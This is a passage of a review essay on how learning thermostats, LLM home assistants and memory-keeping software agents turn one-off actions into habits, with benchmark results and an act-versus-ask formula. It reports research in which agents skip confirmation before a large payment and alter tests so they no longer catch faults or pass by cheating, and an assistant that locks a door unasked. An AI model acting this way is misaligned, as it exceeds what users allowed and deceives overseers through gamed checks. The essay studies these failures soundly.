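Unlike a timetable, preferences organised by activity can apply at any hour. The Californian Nest owner whose household didn't "live by the clock" could ask for a cool bedroom at ten one night and two the next, and the same preference would apply. But he would have to ask each time or set up a rule with a trigger that matched his irregular hours.

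### Where a one-off adjustment gets in

IoTGPT can turn a passing wish into a remembered preference in two ways. Suppose a guest who feels the cold is using the bedroom, and the host changes the proposed 20°C to 23°C in step 6. IoTGPT saves the correction in its task memory under "sleeping" and can retrieve 23°C directly the next time somebody asks for the bedroom to be made ready. Like the thermostat with k = 1 in the earlier example of a guest and a new routine, it learns from a single change.

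The second route is through the log, where the 23°C command joins the history that the language model later summarises. One unusual night may not change the preferred level, but a guest's two-week stay may well change it, and the new level could then affect the fan and any other device that changes the temperature. Yu and colleagues describe no step that would keep a temporary correction out of either store.

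Huang and colleagues' assistant, HomeLLaMA, has a similar weakness. After each conversation, a language model condenses it into a profile entry containing the topic, the person's preferences, the command and the plan the person finally approved. A later entry can update a similar earlier one. Someone who approves a plan for letting in party guests has agreed to it for that evening, but their profile now contains a plan for opening the door.

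These records also reveal more than a thermostat schedule does. An assistant that runs on a company's servers typically sends those servers the user's commands, profile and device states, which together can show when people cook, exercise or go out. HomeLLaMA therefore runs a small model at home. If its answer is not good enough, the user can send a disguised version of the request to a larger model, while the profile and the details of the home stay local.

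Language gives people a better way to prevent these mistakes, because they can tell an assistant things a dial cannot record, such as "only while my mother is here". They can give the reason as they make the change, without a special button for flagging exceptions. The assistant then has to recognise that the sentence limits how long the change should last, and act on that limit after the visit.

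### Whether models use memory correctly

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Midea, a Chinese appliance maker, tested part of this ability in *Trust Your Memory*. They built a set of requests called MemHome from the logs of a real home assistant. For each request, a model has to choose whether to change its memory, use a stored memory to complete the command, or leave memory alone, and then produce the right command or memory entry.

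The 389 test cases include some that the researchers picked because the original user had complained about the response, so failures should be more common here than in everyday use. Two of the strongest general models of 2025 and an eight-billion-parameter model that Guo and colleagues trained for the task got these scores:

| Type of request | Test cases | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Guo and colleagues' model |
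|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use a stored memory | 220 | 70.0% | 77.7% | 74.5% |
| Add or delete a memory | 116 | 79.3% | 82.8% | 75.9% |
| Leave memory alone | 53 | 73.6% | 73.6% | 67.9% |

Even the two general models failed 14 of the 53 requests in the last row. These errors are the closest in the test to learning from a one-off adjustment. However, Guo and colleagues' examples of what an assistant should refuse to store are sensitive details, such as personal identifiers, and facts unrelated to the devices. They do not mention instructions meant to expire.

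The memories in MemHome also differ from most inferred habits because they come from what people tell the assistant, and people can revise or withdraw them in later conversations. An assistant that stores "I like the bedroom at 24 degrees" has to interpret the sentence and apply it in the right room, but it doesn't have to determine whether three warm evenings in a row show a preference.

The training method targets a mistake that would matter in any home, which is an answer that is nearly right. Guo and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and learns from a numerical reward. In simplified notation, when the model has chosen the right type of action, its reward is

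$$r = 0.3\,p + 0.7\,(r_1 \times r_2 \times r_3).$$

Here $p$ is a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the model's confidence in the right type of action. Each of the other three terms is 0 or 1. The term $r_1$ rewards getting details such as the device, room and setting right, $r_2$ rewards keeping the structure of the request, and $r_3$ rewards not storing or using information that should be left out. If the model chooses the wrong type of action, the reward is zero.

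Because the three terms are multiplied, the right temperature in the wrong room scores zero on the second part of the formula. The formula still gives up to 0.3 for choosing the right type, although Guo and colleagues write that any such error cancels the entire reward. When they added the terms instead, the accuracy of their smaller, four-billion-parameter model fell from 62.0 to 57.3 percent.

The check on structure covers the distinction between standing instructions and one-time commands, which thermostats have always handled poorly. "When turning on the washing machine, set the water to 40°C" applies to every wash, while "turn on the washing machine and set the water to 40°C" applies only to the current one. Both give the same result today, and the difference appears only at the next wash.

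Guo and colleagues released a second test, MemHomeLife, which keeps each user's interactions in sequence. An average case covers about 11 days and 14 exchanges, so the test includes preferences that change over time. Scores were lower, with Gemini 2.5 Pro at 68.3 percent and GPT-5 at 64.2 percent. The paper's text gives 78.04 percent for the researchers' own model, but its results table gives 53.3 percent. The table is probably right, because every other accuracy figure reported for this test corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 120, and 78.04 percent does not.

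### Remembering a preference and setting up a rule

*SMH-Bench* (2026), another project involving Midea, covers a wider range of requests. It has 1,100 tasks in simulated homes, the largest with 31 rooms and 135 devices. For requests that change something in the home, the simulator checks that the right devices ended up in the right state and that nothing else changed.

A hundred of the tasks depend on memory. In one, the stored memory lists what the user wants at bedtime, including a target humidity of 50 percent and an indicator light turned off. The user says only "Time to sleep", and the model has to apply those settings. The test supplies the memory, so it measures whether a model can apply a stored preference, not whether the preference should have been stored.

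The following results are for the version of the test in which models had to look up device states themselves, as they would in a real home.

| Model | Simple commands to one device | Use of memory | Scheduled and triggered automations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 86.0% | 64.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.3% | 80.0% | 68.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.0% | 74.0% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 69.3% | 57.0% | 21.3% |

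All four models did worst on automations. This complicates the advice to let people state their rules instead of having the assistant infer them, because an assistant may apply a remembered bedtime preference more reliably than it sets up a rule somebody has just dictated. Newer models have come out since these tests, so the best current assistants may already do better.

In one failure, a user asked for the stair and corridor lights to come on at half brightness whenever sensors detected someone. The model found the relevant sensors but stopped to ask about the areas where some were missing, and never created the rule. A user who missed the question would think the automation was set up. Similarly, the household that accepted an emailed thermostat schedule did not realise that it had never taken effect.

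Larger homes were also harder. When Gemini 3.1 Pro received a full description of the home at the start, its success rate fell from 95.3 percent in the simple homes to 83.8 percent in the most complex one. An assistant is more likely to guess wrong about which lamp someone means when there are more lamps.

The main accuracy score for IoTGPT, unlike the one in *SMH-Bench*, allowed extra actions, which Yu and colleagues counted separately. They gave IoTGPT 97 requests in a simulated home with 26 devices. On the first attempt, it carried out all the required commands for up to 83.5 percent of the requests, depending on the language model. It did better when it could reuse its memory on reworded versions of the same requests.

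On the first attempt, 8 to 22 percent of the requests also led to commands that were not in the reference answer. Given the request "If there's no one at home, save energy", IoTGPT turned off appliances but also locked the door. Yu and colleagues point out that some people would want the door locked. But someone who has gone into the garden without a key would not, and locking a door saves no energy. Yu and colleagues also found that more capable models tended to add more such commands.

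### Fifteen people and somebody else's habits

Yu and colleagues then ran two user studies with the same 15 people, aged 24 to 32, in sessions of 60 to 80 minutes. In the first, participants judged how well three assistants adapted to a person's preferences. The assistants handled eight requests in one simulated home, then the same eight in a home with some different devices, such as a fan instead of an air conditioner.

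On a scale of 1 to 7, participants rated how well each assistant matched the device settings to the preferences, without knowing which assistant had produced which result. IoTGPT averaged 6.0 before the devices changed and 5.6 afterward. The better of the two older research assistants scored 3.0 and 3.2, respectively.

However, the preferences belonged to an imaginary person rather than the participants. The researchers had no time to collect anyone's history, so they had a language model, GPT-4o, generate 100 log entries for this person. They explained the resulting preferences to the participants, who then rated how well each assistant followed them. One participant said the system seemed to suggest useful patterns "that I hadn't recognized myself". Since the patterns had been invented, the comment is a sign of how persuasive a suggestion can be.

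The second study compared IoTGPT with SmartThings, Samsung's app for building home automations. Participants set up three automations. The first turned on a dining-room light when someone opened the fridge, and the hardest used at least six devices to prepare a bedroom for the night. Participants reported less effort with IoTGPT than with SmartThings, most clearly on the hardest task. One participant said of SmartThings, "I wasn't sure if I was setting things correctly."

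This is good evidence that describing an automation is easier than assembling it from menus, at least for young adults in their first hour. It doesn't show whether the automation would suit them a week later. One participant also complained that an assistant had suddenly raised a television's volume to 100. IoTGPT relies on the user to catch commands like that in the final review, and Yu and colleagues want future versions to have built-in limits.

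### Choosing when to help

An assistant that remembers habits also needs to choose when to act on them. The closest test of this comes from outside the home. *ProAgent* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025; not the Yang and colleagues who studied Nest owners) describes an assistant for smart glasses that offers help without being asked. For example, it might show the next train as the wearer approaches a station.

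ProAgent continuously tracks the wearer's location, movement and conversation, but normally takes a picture only once a minute. It takes one every five seconds when the wearer is moving or near a place such as a shop. A language model that can interpret images uses this data and the wearer's stored preferences to predict whether the wearer wants help. Before displaying a message, ProAgent checks that the wearer is looking steadily at something and that the message is not too similar to a recent one. Removing these two checks nearly doubled the number of messages but barely changed the system's overall accuracy score.

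Twenty people recorded 92 hours of their daily lives, then watched the recordings and marked when they would have wanted help. The average window for acceptable help lasted only 2.8 minutes. ProAgent timed its help up to 27.7 percent more accurately than the systems it was compared with.

The assistant's mistakes resembled a learning thermostat's. It compared prices for someone who wanted comparisons only for expensive purchases, and it displayed bus times when the wearer was just walking past a stop. The wearer can correct it aloud, and a language model combines the comment with the time and place to infer a preference, such as not wanting bus times when passing that stop. These learned preferences reduced unwanted help by 5.8 percent.

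This correction is more precise than turning a dial because it records something about the circumstances. It can still turn a passing mood into a lasting preference, because ProAgent replaces an old preference when a new one conflicts with it. A remark made on a hurried morning could remove help that the person usually likes.

The same 20 people later rated the help that ProAgent had generated from their recordings. Seventeen were satisfied and said they would use it in daily life, and 15 did not find it intrusive. However, they were judging the messages afterwards, which is easier than having them appear during a conversation. They preferred concrete information, such as an arrival time, to being asked whether they needed help.

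### A month of use, measured by completed tasks

Most of these tests lasted minutes for each participant or had no participants. The main exception is a month-long trial in which Guo and colleagues added their memory method to a working home assistant. Over millions of requests from real users, the share of tasks completed was 1.34 percent higher than with the existing version.

The size and setting of the trial make this better evidence of everyday usefulness than any score in a simulated home. But Guo and colleagues do not define a completed task or give a margin of error, and they report a "noticeable reduction" in memory-related errors without a figure. A measure of completed commands might count it as a success if the assistant remembered a guest's preferred temperature and applied it after the guest had left.

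None of these tests covers exceptions, changed routines and homes with several residents together.

| Test | Exceptions to a habit | Changed routines | Several residents | Did anyone live with the system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, IoTGPT | No | No, only changed devices | No, one imaginary person | No |
| Guo and colleagues, MemHome and the month-long trial | Only information that should not be stored | Yes, if the user states the change | No, the model is not told who is speaking | Yes, for a month, but without reported interviews |
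| *SMH-Bench* | Only immediate corrections | No | No | No |
| Yang and colleagues, ProAgent | Yes, through spoken feedback | Not directly | No, each wearer separately | No, people rated help generated from recordings |

The lack of tests with several residents is a serious gap, because a shared memory can mix up residents' conflicting preferences. If one partner says "make the bedroom ready for sleep", the assistant might use a correctly stored temperature that the other partner chose. Even for one person, IoTGPT has no good way to choose between a cool room and a quiet one when the air conditioner is noisy.

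Researchers do not seem to have published a study in which they followed households using a language-model home assistant for weeks and also asked residents what they thought it had learned. Yu and colleagues call for longer studies. Interviewers discovered many of the hidden mismatches with the Nest only after a year or more, when they asked owners to look at their schedules and energy histories. Researchers could similarly show each resident an assistant's stored preferences and ask whose they are and whether they still apply.

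## Which findings hold for software agents

Software agents that handle mail, calendars, files and messages often keep a memory between sessions, such as a log of past activity or notes they write for themselves. Like a thermostat's learned schedule, this memory lets the agent act without new instructions each time. A finding about home systems should apply to these agents only if they share the condition that produced it.

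| Finding at home | Condition that produced it | Conclusion for software agents |
|---|---|---|
| One-off actions learned as habits | The log recorded the action but not the reason | Holds in changed form: an agent may receive the reason and still lose it |
| Silence read as approval | The device counted a lack of adjustments, though people missed much of what it did | Holds for agents that count silence |
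| Corrections that confuse the learner | A turn of the dial was both an instruction for now and evidence about later | Holds in changed form: words are clearer, but agents apply them too widely |
| People changing their behaviour to suit the system | Owners realised that their actions trained the device | Unknown |
| Monitoring that fades | The schedule settled, and many mistakes caused no discomfort | Unknown, but agents share the condition |
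| One person's habits binding others | Residents shared one temperature, and one of them ran the controls | Fails for private files, unknown for shared ones |

Most of the direct evidence comes from simulations published in 2026. It shows what kinds of mistakes agents make, but not how often they make them for real users.

### One-off requests that become standing rules

The Californian Nest owner who turned the temperature down for his pregnant daughter had no way to tell the thermostat about her visit, but people can explain such reasons to a software agent in words. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents remember the intended scope of a user's instruction. The researchers, who work at Princeton University and Anthropic, mostly tested Anthropic's own Claude models.

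The agents did small coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, a scripted user objected with lines such as "you don't need to keep asking me". The agent then finished the chore and wrote a note for later sessions. Between 69 and 94 percent of these notes, depending on the model, contained a standing rule. In one, the agent wrote that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions".

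The agents then started new sessions with the notes and received 200 simulated tasks with much higher stakes, half in coding and half in everyday life. Each task contained a reason to check with the user first. Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead without checking in less than 1 percent of runs. With notes, Sonnet did so in about 80 percent and Opus in 49 to 58 percent. In the paper's main illustration, an agent that learned not to ask during a clean-up later sends a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account.

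Some of the notes were arguably fair summaries, since "keep asking" suggests a preference that applies to more than one file. But the agents also dropped limits the user had stated. When the user said "you should prioritize speed here", only 32 of 575 notes limited that goal to the current task.

An agent can lose the limits on when a habit applies, either when it writes a note or when it uses one. Suppose skipping confirmation is right only for clean-ups, and a share $q$ of later tasks are not clean-ups. An agent that follows its notes exactly makes no mistakes with the note "skip confirmation during clean-ups", but with the note "skip confirmation" it wrongly skips confirmation on a share $q$ of its tasks.

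To see how much the notes contributed to the problem, Liang and colleagues gave some agents the raw transcript of the earlier session instead. On single-item tasks, the two models acted unsafely 4 to 20 times as often with notes as with transcripts. Keeping the full transcript is only a partial remedy, however, because transcripts could do as much harm as notes when the agent carried out a batch of decisions that somebody had already reviewed.

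Agents that learn from logs of behaviour have the same problem as learning thermostats. A baseline prompt in *Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling* (2026) instructs a model to assume that a value the user has often chosen is a preference. But in an example from *PersonaTrail* (2026), someone on a film website repeatedly clicks both "Mystery" and a filter for ratings above 6.0, and counting the clicks cannot show which of these matters for a new request. Logs also contain behaviour that reflects no preference. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) imitates this by making about 20 percent of its recorded searches, clicks and purchases uninformative or misleading.

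*HABIT-Bench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) directly tested how agents handle exceptions and changed habits, using invented histories of 114 users over many sessions. For example, a stable cooking habit left ten traces in a user's history, including three confirmed repeats, a one-time exception and a suggestion the user had rejected. The agent chose one of four actions for each new request, so random guessing would score 25 percent.

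The best of eight memory methods scored 33.6 percent, while giving the same model a compressed version of the history scored 42.0 percent. Another model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, chose correctly only 39 to 58 percent of the time, depending on the subject, even when the researchers gave it the past sessions they had marked as evidence. The models had trouble interpreting the evidence as well as finding it.

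An agent that ignored its memory would avoid all these mistakes but would also be much less useful. *MemCalib* (2026) therefore measures both overuse and underuse of memories. *OP-Bench* (2026) focuses on overuse, which a good recall score can hide.

### What silence means

Nest's redesigned algorithm counted a lack of adjustments as satisfaction. A software agent can at least announce its plans, but the user may not respond.

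*Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) contains such a case. A user mentions an invitation to an open house. The assistant says it will accept, and that from now on it will accept invitations directly whenever the calendar is free. In one version, the user tells it to make that the default, while in the other, the user asks how to get grass stains out of jeans. Months later, a colleague invites the user to birthday drinks on a free evening. The assistant should accept at once if the user approved the default, but should ask first if the user only changed the subject.

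Designers can decide whether to treat silence as feedback. In *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a model scores an assistant's work from the user's reactions. Its instructions exclude silence, moving on without comment, sarcasm, and thanks for the effort, but count building on the result as acceptance.

A prompt in *DRACULA* (2026), which concerns agents that do research for people, takes the opposite approach by instructing a model to treat any proposed action the user did not select as one the user disliked. But users might also pass over an action because they have already chosen enough, so an agent can learn a dislike the user doesn't have.

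*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) reports that users simulated by language models gave positive feedback in 99.62 percent of cases, while human users more often gave no explicit feedback. An agent tested only on such simulated users would rarely have to interpret silence, so the tests can miss mistakes it makes in doing so.

### Corrections that reach too far

The Nest thermostat had to infer from a turn of the dial how much to change its future settings. A user can tell a software agent what it did wrong, but the agent can still apply the correction to things the user had no complaint about.

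In another experiment by Liang and colleagues, users described a setback caused by lenient feedback, such as a report that someone had approved without checking, and were frustrated that they had been reassured instead of corrected. The agents wrote notes about this and later judged other work by the user. The five Claude models reported flaws in at most 4 percent of sound arguments without the notes, but with them Opus 4.7 did so in about 60 percent and Claude Sonnet 5 in 64.5 percent.

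Notes from users who had asked for kindness after a painful event had the opposite effect, and Sonnet 4.6 missed the errors in 29 percent of incorrect mathematical solutions, up from 22 percent. The agents correctly inferred which way each user wanted them to change, but they applied the change to work that needed accurate judgment.

An agent can also overgeneralise from a correct repair. Liang and colleagues had agents fix software in which the program was right and an automatic test was out of date, so the correct fix was to change the test. After ten such sessions, the agents worked on programs with a broken safeguard and a correct test. In 82 percent of runs with its own notes, Sonnet 5 changed the test so that it no longer caught the fault. It did so in 3 percent of runs without memory and less than 1 percent with transcripts. In one case, several models changed a test so that it allowed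 an unknown user to delete data.

A software agent can limit how widely a correction applies by storing it with its circumstances, as the smart-glasses assistant from Yang and colleagues does. But a wearer who dislikes reminders at bus stops may then have to repeat the correction at each stop.

### Adapting, checking and sharing

Researchers do not seem to have published field studies of how people adapt to agents with memories, how long they keep checking them, or how they share them. The evidence on these three findings is therefore indirect.

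Some Nest owners deliberately limited their adjustments once they understood that the thermostat was learning from them. Yang and Newman call this co-adaptation and cite earlier research that found it among users of configurable and collaborative software, so it is not limited to heating. People who know that an agent takes notes might avoid casual remarks such as "no need to check", and the results of *The Memory Trap* suggest this would be wise. But it would also be more work for them, and the agent would learn from what they were willing to say in front of it.

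Nest owners stopped looking at their schedules once the schedules had settled, and some then missed the thermostat's mistakes. People notice a cold room within minutes, but they notice a misfiled message only when they look for it or when somebody complains that they never replied. Software agents therefore also give people little reason to keep checking, probably even less than thermostats do.

An agent can offer a better record of its decisions than a thermostat does. In *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (2026), some participants could not tell whether an assistant called SpotMe was silent on purpose or just slow. All 16 participants then reviewed a log of its decisions to act or stay silent, and they agreed that seeing the decisions to stay silent helped them understand the system, although some still questioned its choices. But they read the log as part of a study, and in everyday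 use people might lose interest in it, as Nest owners did with the Energy History.

Reading an agent's memory may not be enough either. A thermostat schedule shows what the device will do at seven on Wednesday, but an agent's note is only something a model will read before it decides. Liang and colleagues had 599 notes rated for how far they exceeded the user's instruction, and 93 percent exceeded it. However, the ratings did not consistently predict how often the notes led to unsafe actions, so a user could check the wording carefully and still miss a dangerous note.

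At home, one person's habits constrained others because everyone lived with the same temperature. The same applies to software agents that manage a shared calendar or a team's folders, and to a lesser extent to agents that send messages, since every message has a recipient. It does not apply when an agent sorts one person's private files. *HABIT-Bench* keeps each user's memory separate, so it cannot measure conflicts between users. Zhang and colleagues mention another test, BenchPreS, which examines whether agents apply a user's preferences appropriately when they write to third parties, a narrower issue than whose habits should govern a shared calendar.

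### Agents can ask, but rarely do

Agents can ask about a reason that they cannot infer. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do, using 130 tasks in a simulated iPhone with 26 apps. The agents received 3,051 past events from the life of an invented user, Jordan Avery, and could question a language model playing the user.

Every task left out at least one detail. If the request is "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", the agent can find the restaurant in past reservations, but not the time or the number of guests, which are specific to this booking. The researchers marked each missing detail as one the agent could infer or one it had to ask for.

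Claude Opus 5 did best of the seven agents. It carried out 91.6 percent of the required operations but got everything right in only 47.7 percent of tasks. No agent obtained more than about 44 percent of the details that only the user knew. Between 23 and 40 percent of what the agents asked for was unnecessary because it was in the history, irrelevant or already requested.

Some agents noticed missing information in a request and guessed, while others never noticed it. One agent, asked to book a return trip but given no dates, kept the dates the app had filled in instead of treating them as the user's choice. Agents were better at noticing obstacles on the screen. They asked 2.3 times as many questions as usual when the user's preferred option was unavailable.

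Ning and colleagues then told two of the agents to look for gaps and ask about them before starting.

| Agent | Necessary details obtained | Share of requests that were necessary | Tasks completed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, usual behaviour | 25.7% | 60.4% | 39.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, told to ask first | 85.0% | 42.5% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, usual behaviour | 21.2% | 70.6% | 26.2% |
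| Qwen3.8-27B, told to ask first | 69.0% | 60.9% | 35.4% |

The instruction made both agents more successful, but it also led them to ask more needless questions. A longer history helped agents infer preferences and spared the user some questions. However, Qwen3.8-27B obtained fewer of the details that it could not have known from the person's habits, 21.2 percent with the longer history compared with 33.6 percent with the shorter one.

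Asking is probably harder than it looks from these figures. The simulated user answered every question immediately, whereas residents in one heating trial left almost all their notifications unopened. But someone who has just asked for a restaurant booking is more likely to answer a question about it than someone at work is to answer one about a radiator.

### The choice between acting and asking

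An agent needs a way to judge when a question is worth the interruption. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes one used in LookOut, a Microsoft program. LookOut read the email a person had open and estimated the chance that they wanted to schedule something. Depending on that estimate, it did nothing, asked, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

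Horvitz assigns a utility to each combination of what the system does and what the user wants. A simplified version needs four quantities:

- $p$ is the chance that the user wants the action.
- $b$ is the benefit if they do.
- $c$ is the cost if they don't.
- $a$ is the cost of asking.

Doing nothing has a value of zero. If people answer questions correctly and the agent obeys the answer, the other two choices are worth

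$$V_{\text{act}} = pb - (1-p)c, \qquad V_{\text{ask}} = pb - a.$$

Acting beats doing nothing when $pb$ is greater than $(1-p)c$, which rearranges to

$$p > \frac{c}{b+c}.$$

To compare asking with acting, subtract $pb$ from both values. Asking is better when

$$a < (1-p)c.$$

The right-hand side is the expected damage from acting without asking. A question is worth its cost if it prevents more damage than that.

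This example uses $b = 1$, $a = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$. These values and the costs in the table are invented, but they show how much depends on the type of action.

| | Thermostat change, $c = 2$ | Sent message, $c = 50$ |
|---|---|---|
| Value of acting | 0.7 | −4.1 |
| Value of asking | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Acting beats doing nothing when $p$ is above | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Acting beats asking when $p$ is above | 0.75 | 0.99 |
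| Best choice at $p = 0.9$ | Act | Ask |

The agent is equally sure of the user's wishes in both columns. It should change the temperature without asking because the person can easily change it back. Nobody can reliably take back a message, so being right nine times out of ten is not good enough to send one without asking. $c$ has to describe the particular action, not just its category, because some messages are trivial and some temperature changes are serious for a frail person or a pet.

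Horvitz also points out that an unwanted action is worse when the user is concentrating on something else, so the system should then require a higher probability that the user wants the action before taking it. LookOut let users set the utilities or the thresholds themselves. If a user didn't answer its question, it waited for a while and then withdrew without acting.

The formula also helps explain what went wrong in *The Memory Trap*. A user who objects to questions during a clean-up has shown that $a$ is high. This can justify not asking about small decisions, but it does not justify making the payment, because $a$ does not affect the value of acting. If $a$ rose to 2, asking about the action in the right-hand column would be worth −1.1 and acting would still be worth −4.1, so the agent should do nothing.

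*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a scheme with three tiers. Agents carry out low-risk, reversible, routine actions by themselves. They also take medium-risk actions without stopping, but notify the user. They wait for approval before anything high-risk, irreversible or expensive. This is easier to build than a system that estimates four quantities. But the tiers don't account for how confident the agent is, and notifications protect users only if they read them.

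### When the estimate comes from silence

The formula works only if $p$ is roughly right. An agent that counts silence as approval will overestimate $p$, because people can object only to actions they notice.

Let $d$ be the chance that a user notices an unwanted action and objects to it. If nobody objects to the actions they wanted, the agent's estimate settles at

$$\hat{p} = 1 - (1-p)d.$$

Suppose an agent sends 1,000 messages, of which the user wanted 900, and the user objects to only one in 20 of the unwanted ones. The agent receives five objections and estimates $p$ at 0.995. With $c = 50$, it calculates the value of acting as 0.745 and the value of asking as 0.495, so it keeps sending messages, although the true value of acting is −4.1. More data cannot correct this, because another 1,000 messages would produce only about five more objections and make the agent more confident in the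 wrong estimate.

Asking the user directly gives better evidence. If the agent had asked about a random 50 of the 1,000 messages and received honest answers, it could have expected about five refusals, which gives the correct estimate of 0.9. But an agent that follows the formula stops asking once its estimate is high enough, so it no longer receives answers that could show the estimate is wrong. It would have to keep asking occasionally, even when asking seemed unnecessary.

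In these terms, $d$ is high for a thermostat that lets an occupied living room get cold, and close to zero for one that cools an empty house all weekend. LookOut learned partly from whether people opened their calendar soon after reading a message. It was an easy case because a calendar that appears over an email is hard to miss and takes a moment to close. The smart-glasses assistant from Yang and colleagues is similar, since its tools mostly look up information such as prices and bus times, and the wearer sees the result. An agent that archives mail or sends replies in the background has a low $d$ and a potentially high $c$.

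### Would a better model know the reason?

More capable models might make much of this unnecessary by inferring what people mean. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026) tests whether agents meet requirements that users leave unstated. For instance, someone who turns on "Do Not Disturb" for a medical appointment may still want calls from emergency contacts. A thoughtful human assistant would realise this without asking, and a model can learn to do so too.

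Some of the failures look like a lack of skill. In *HABIT-Bench*, two human reviewers saw the relevant evidence for a sample of the questions. When both found a valid answer, they agreed at least 93 percent of the time in every subject. The evidence was therefore usually sufficient, and a better model could make better use of it. *HABIT-Bench* did not test the strongest models available in 2026.

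But capability does not reliably prevent overgeneralisation. Liang and colleagues also tested models on programming tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating. Notes from legitimate repairs raised the cheating rate from 29 to 74 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, but by only 4 percentage points for the weaker Sonnet 4.6. The rate for the strongest model tested, Claude Fable 5, rose only from 18 to 19 percent. That supports the optimistic view, but the same model found flaws in 54 percent of sound arguments after users had asked for rigour.

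Even an agent that interprets evidence perfectly is limited by the evidence it has. Suppose that two people archive a weekly newsletter unread four times in a row. One has lost interest, and the other has a deadline and plans to catch up later. An agent that sees only these actions cannot tell the two people apart, just as a thermostat cannot tell a guest from a new routine. Access to both people's calendars might reveal the deadline, but it would reduce their privacy. Some reasons are not recorded anywhere, such as the number of guests at tomorrow's dinner, and sometimes people have not made up their minds.

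In such cases, the best a model can do is estimate $p$ accurately. If 70 percent of people with this record have lost interest, $p$ is 0.7 for both of these readers, however capable the model is. With $b$ and $a$ as before, the agent should unsubscribe without asking if that is easy to reverse, say with $c = 1$. It should ask before permanently deleting the back issues, which might have a $c$ of 5.
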